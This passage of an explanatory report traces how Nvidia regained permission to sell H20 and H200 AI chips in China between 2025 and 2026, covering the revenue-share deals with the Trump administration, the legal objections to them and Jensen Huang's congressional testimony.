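Huang flew to Beijing on April 17, two days after the disclosure, at the invitation of a Chinese trade group. He met Vice Premier He Lifeng and told the group's head that Nvidia would adapt its products to comply with the American rules, according to Chinese state media cited by Tam and Tam. By late May he had ruled out another version of the H20. "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," he told investors, referring to the H20's chip generation. Nvidia would need either a design from a newer generation or a change of policy in Washington to sell AI chips in China again.

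## The return of H20 sales and the bargaining over later chips

Huang pushed for a change of policy. In May 2025, at the Computex trade show in Taiwan, he told reporters that export control had failed, a remark that gave Tom's Hardware the title of its article *Export control was a failure*. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He also praised Trump for scrapping the Biden administration's "diffusion rule," which would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world, calling the decision "a great reversal of a wrong policy." Trump's own administration had stopped H20 sales to China, but Huang made it easier for Trump to back down by blaming Biden for the controls.

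Meanwhile, two people linked to the April restriction had left the government. Waltz, the national security adviser whom House leaders had pressed to act on the H20, lost his post on May 1. Musk, who had reportedly persuaded Trump to end the pause, left at the end of May and fell out with him publicly a week later.

### The July reversal

Huang also had allies inside the administration. The New York Times reported in July that he had worked with David Sacks, the venture capitalist in charge of AI policy at the White House, to win Trump over. Sacks wanted American chips to become the world's standard and argued, as Huang did, that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

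Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had promised tough chip controls in January, was defending H20 sales on CNBC by July 15. He said the chip was "not even our third best" and that the United States should sell China enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack." He spoke after the decision, so his remarks show that he supported the sales but not that he had pushed for them.

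Huang met Trump at the White House on July 10. Four days later, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it of licenses. AMD soon reported similar news about its MI308.

The meeting is better documented than the conversation at Mar-a-Lago. Its date is known, nobody disputes that it took place, and the Times reported that Huang used it to argue for the sales. But no public record shows what Trump replied or whether he had already decided.

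Most of the opponents were outside the administration, and they did not change its decision. Senator Warren and Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to Huang on July 11 to warn him about the companies he might meet on a trip to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, asked Lutnick to keep the ban. In late July, 20 security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the reversal a strategic mistake.

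### The trade truce as an explanation

Officials gave a different reason for the reversal. Lutnick said the H20 was part of a deal with China over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks.

In April, China had restricted exports of rare earth metals and the magnets made from them in response to Trump's tariffs. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers depend on these magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. The two governments agreed on a truce in Geneva in May, and in London in June they agreed on a plan to carry it out. In early July, the Trump administration lifted restrictions it had placed on chip design software weeks before. The administration was therefore already giving up export controls in return for magnets, which makes the official explanation believable.

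There is reason to doubt that a bargain with Beijing fully explains the reversal. In June, U.S. officials had said that the H20 controls were not up for negotiation. They also had a motive to describe the reversal as a bargain, since the alternative was to admit that a company had talked the president out of a security measure. Beijing showed little interest in the chip once it was available, which would be odd if Chinese negotiators had made it a priority, though they may have wanted Washington to retreat on export controls in general.

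The two explanations are compatible. The truce gave Trump a reason to offer China something, and Huang had spent two months arguing that offering the H20 would be harmless. The truce alone does not explain why Trump then asked Nvidia for money.

### The 15 percent revenue share

BIS issued no H20 licenses for more than three weeks after Nvidia's announcement. Huang met Trump again on August 6, and the Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing them two days later. The newspaper then revealed that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China.

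Trump confirmed this at a press conference on August 11. He said he had asked Huang for 20 percent in return for approving the sales, and that Huang had talked him down to 15. Fifteen percent of the $8 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia had expected to lose in a single quarter would have been $1.2 billion.

Lawyers quickly raised two objections. The first rests on the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters for services, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value and did not fairly match the exporters' use of the harbors. A 15 percent share of revenue has the same defect, since a license does not cost more to process when the chips are more expensive.

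The payment also appears to conflict with the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most of BIS's powers. Under the act, "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application, and Trump had described the payment as a condition of approval.

The administration could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, and that a voluntary payment is neither a tax nor a fee. This defense is weak if the government would otherwise have refused the licenses. Still, a court might never have tested it, because the companies with the clearest right to sue wanted the licenses.

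Other critics objected to putting any price on export licenses. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, as saying, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips, and they're not casino chips either." If the H20 would help the Chinese military, a payment to the Treasury does not change that, and if it would not, there was no security reason to require a license. A revenue share also gives the government a financial interest in approving exports that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

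Trump answered that the H20 was "obsolete." That fairly described its computing power but not its memory bandwidth. His press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the arrangement, and Bessent suggested that it could become a model for other industries. Nvidia said only that it followed the rules the government set for its sales abroad.

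Nvidia never paid. It told investors in late August 2025 that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 percent or more but had not published a regulation requiring it. Its general counsel, Timothy Teter, gave the same account under oath in December 2026. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* quotes him as saying he had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." Teter agreed with the critics, citing both the 2018 law and the Constitution.

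Teter's account is convincing because it matches what Nvidia told investors at the time. It also qualifies the many reports that Nvidia "agreed" to the share. Huang may have accepted the figure in conversation with Trump, but his company declined to pay until there was a legal basis for it, and the government issued licenses anyway.

### China's response to the H20

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for chips that report their location, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any "backdoor" that would let an outsider monitor or control them, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.

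In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted Chinese leaders and led regulators to discourage purchases more firmly. Beijing already wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, so the remark probably affected the timing more than the policy. Later that month, Nvidia asked some suppliers to suspend work on the H20.

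The effect is visible in Nvidia's results:

| Quarter ending | H20 sales |
|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion, all before the April 9 cutoff |
| July 27, 2025 | None to China; about $650 million to a customer elsewhere |
| October 26, 2025 | About $50 million |

The $650 million sale is awkward for Nvidia, which had said in April that the chip had no market outside China. The sale let the company reverse $180 million of its inventory write-down.

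Kress had told investors in August that H20 sales could reach $2 billion to $5 billion in the October quarter if political obstacles eased. Actual sales were about $50 million, or about 1 percent of H20 sales in the quarter before the ban took full effect. Kress said large orders had never materialized, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. At roughly $12,000 a chip, the sales amounted to about 4,200 H20s. A 15 percent share would have brought the government $7.5 million.

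Those results weaken the case for the reversal. Huang and Sacks had argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but Beijing could discourage the purchases whenever it chose. The results do not show, however, how many H20s China would have bought without Washington's ban. Chinese companies had ordered the chip in bulk that spring, and the ban gave their government a new reason to distrust an American supplier.

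### The ballroom donation and the H200

In October 2025, Nvidia gave $25 million toward the ballroom Trump was building at the White House. It paid through a nonprofit, the Trust for the National Mall, and asked for anonymity, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). Huang acknowledged the gift that month but not the amount. He also said Trump would decide whether Nvidia could sell its newer Blackwell chips in China.

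By late November, after Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to a further trade truce, the administration was considering sales of the H200, which has about the same computing power as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. Huang met Trump on December 3 and said afterward that they had discussed export controls, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Five days later, Trump approved H200 sales to vetted Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the government. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) cites Financial Times reporting that Huang's efforts to persuade Trump had frustrated national security officials.

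The administration put the approval into effect in January 2026 and found a new way to collect its share. H200s made in Taiwan had to pass through the United States for independent testing on their way to China, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on them when they entered. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports, so the tariff is easier to defend than the 15 percent share, although critics can still argue that it is an export tax in substance.

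Nvidia also helped negotiate the security conditions. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent the draft conditions to Teter, who passed them to Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance and returned their edits, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026). Files the committee released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for sale to Chinese companies. By BIS's measure, those chips have as much computing power as 3.9 million H20s. The licensed total does not show how many chips Nvidia delivered.

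### Huang's testimony in December 2026

Huang described the bargaining under oath on December 1, 2026, to House committees investigating whether Nvidia's chips had reached China illegally and how the administration enforced its controls. He said that Trump "started at 50 percent" and that he himself suggested 15 before accepting 25.

| Chip | Trump's opening demand | Huang's counteroffer | Outcome |
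|---|---|---|---|
| H20, August 2025 | 20% | 15% | 15%, never paid |
| H200, December 2025 | 50% | 15% | 25% |

Huang said that at a 50 percent share it would have been "very difficult for us to make any profit," according to Raw Story's *'Do you have a memory disorder?'* (2026). He was probably exaggerating. Without the H20 charge, Nvidia's gross margin in the spring of 2025 would have been 71 percent. At that margin, a 50 percent share would have left 21 cents of each dollar of sales to cover research, overheads and profit, and a 25 percent share leaves 46 cents.

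He also testified that the White House had asked for the ballroom donation. Someone there contacted a member of his team and "presented options of what other people have done," and Nvidia's board chose $25 million. Huang said he did not know who made the request, but that it was not Trump. He said there was "no relationship" between the gift and the H200 decision.

No public evidence contradicts that denial. Other companies gave as much without seeking chip licenses, and the new truce with China could also explain the approval. But Huang had strong reasons to deny a link, and Trump had helped to restore him as Nvidia's chief executive only a week earlier, after Huang resigned in November. Huang has said that the White House asked Nvidia for money while the president was deciding what it could sell. Nvidia's payment in this case is confirmed, unlike a payment for the Mar-a-Lago dinner.

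The April 2025 dinner is not among the 13 subjects listed in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Cameron's account and Mollman's *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (2026) don't mention it either.

Huang told the committees that he spoke to Trump a handful of times a year, mostly by phone and usually alone. They rarely texted and never emailed. He said he routinely removed messages from his phone. When investigators asked whether he had deleted any messages with Trump, he answered, "I don't recall."
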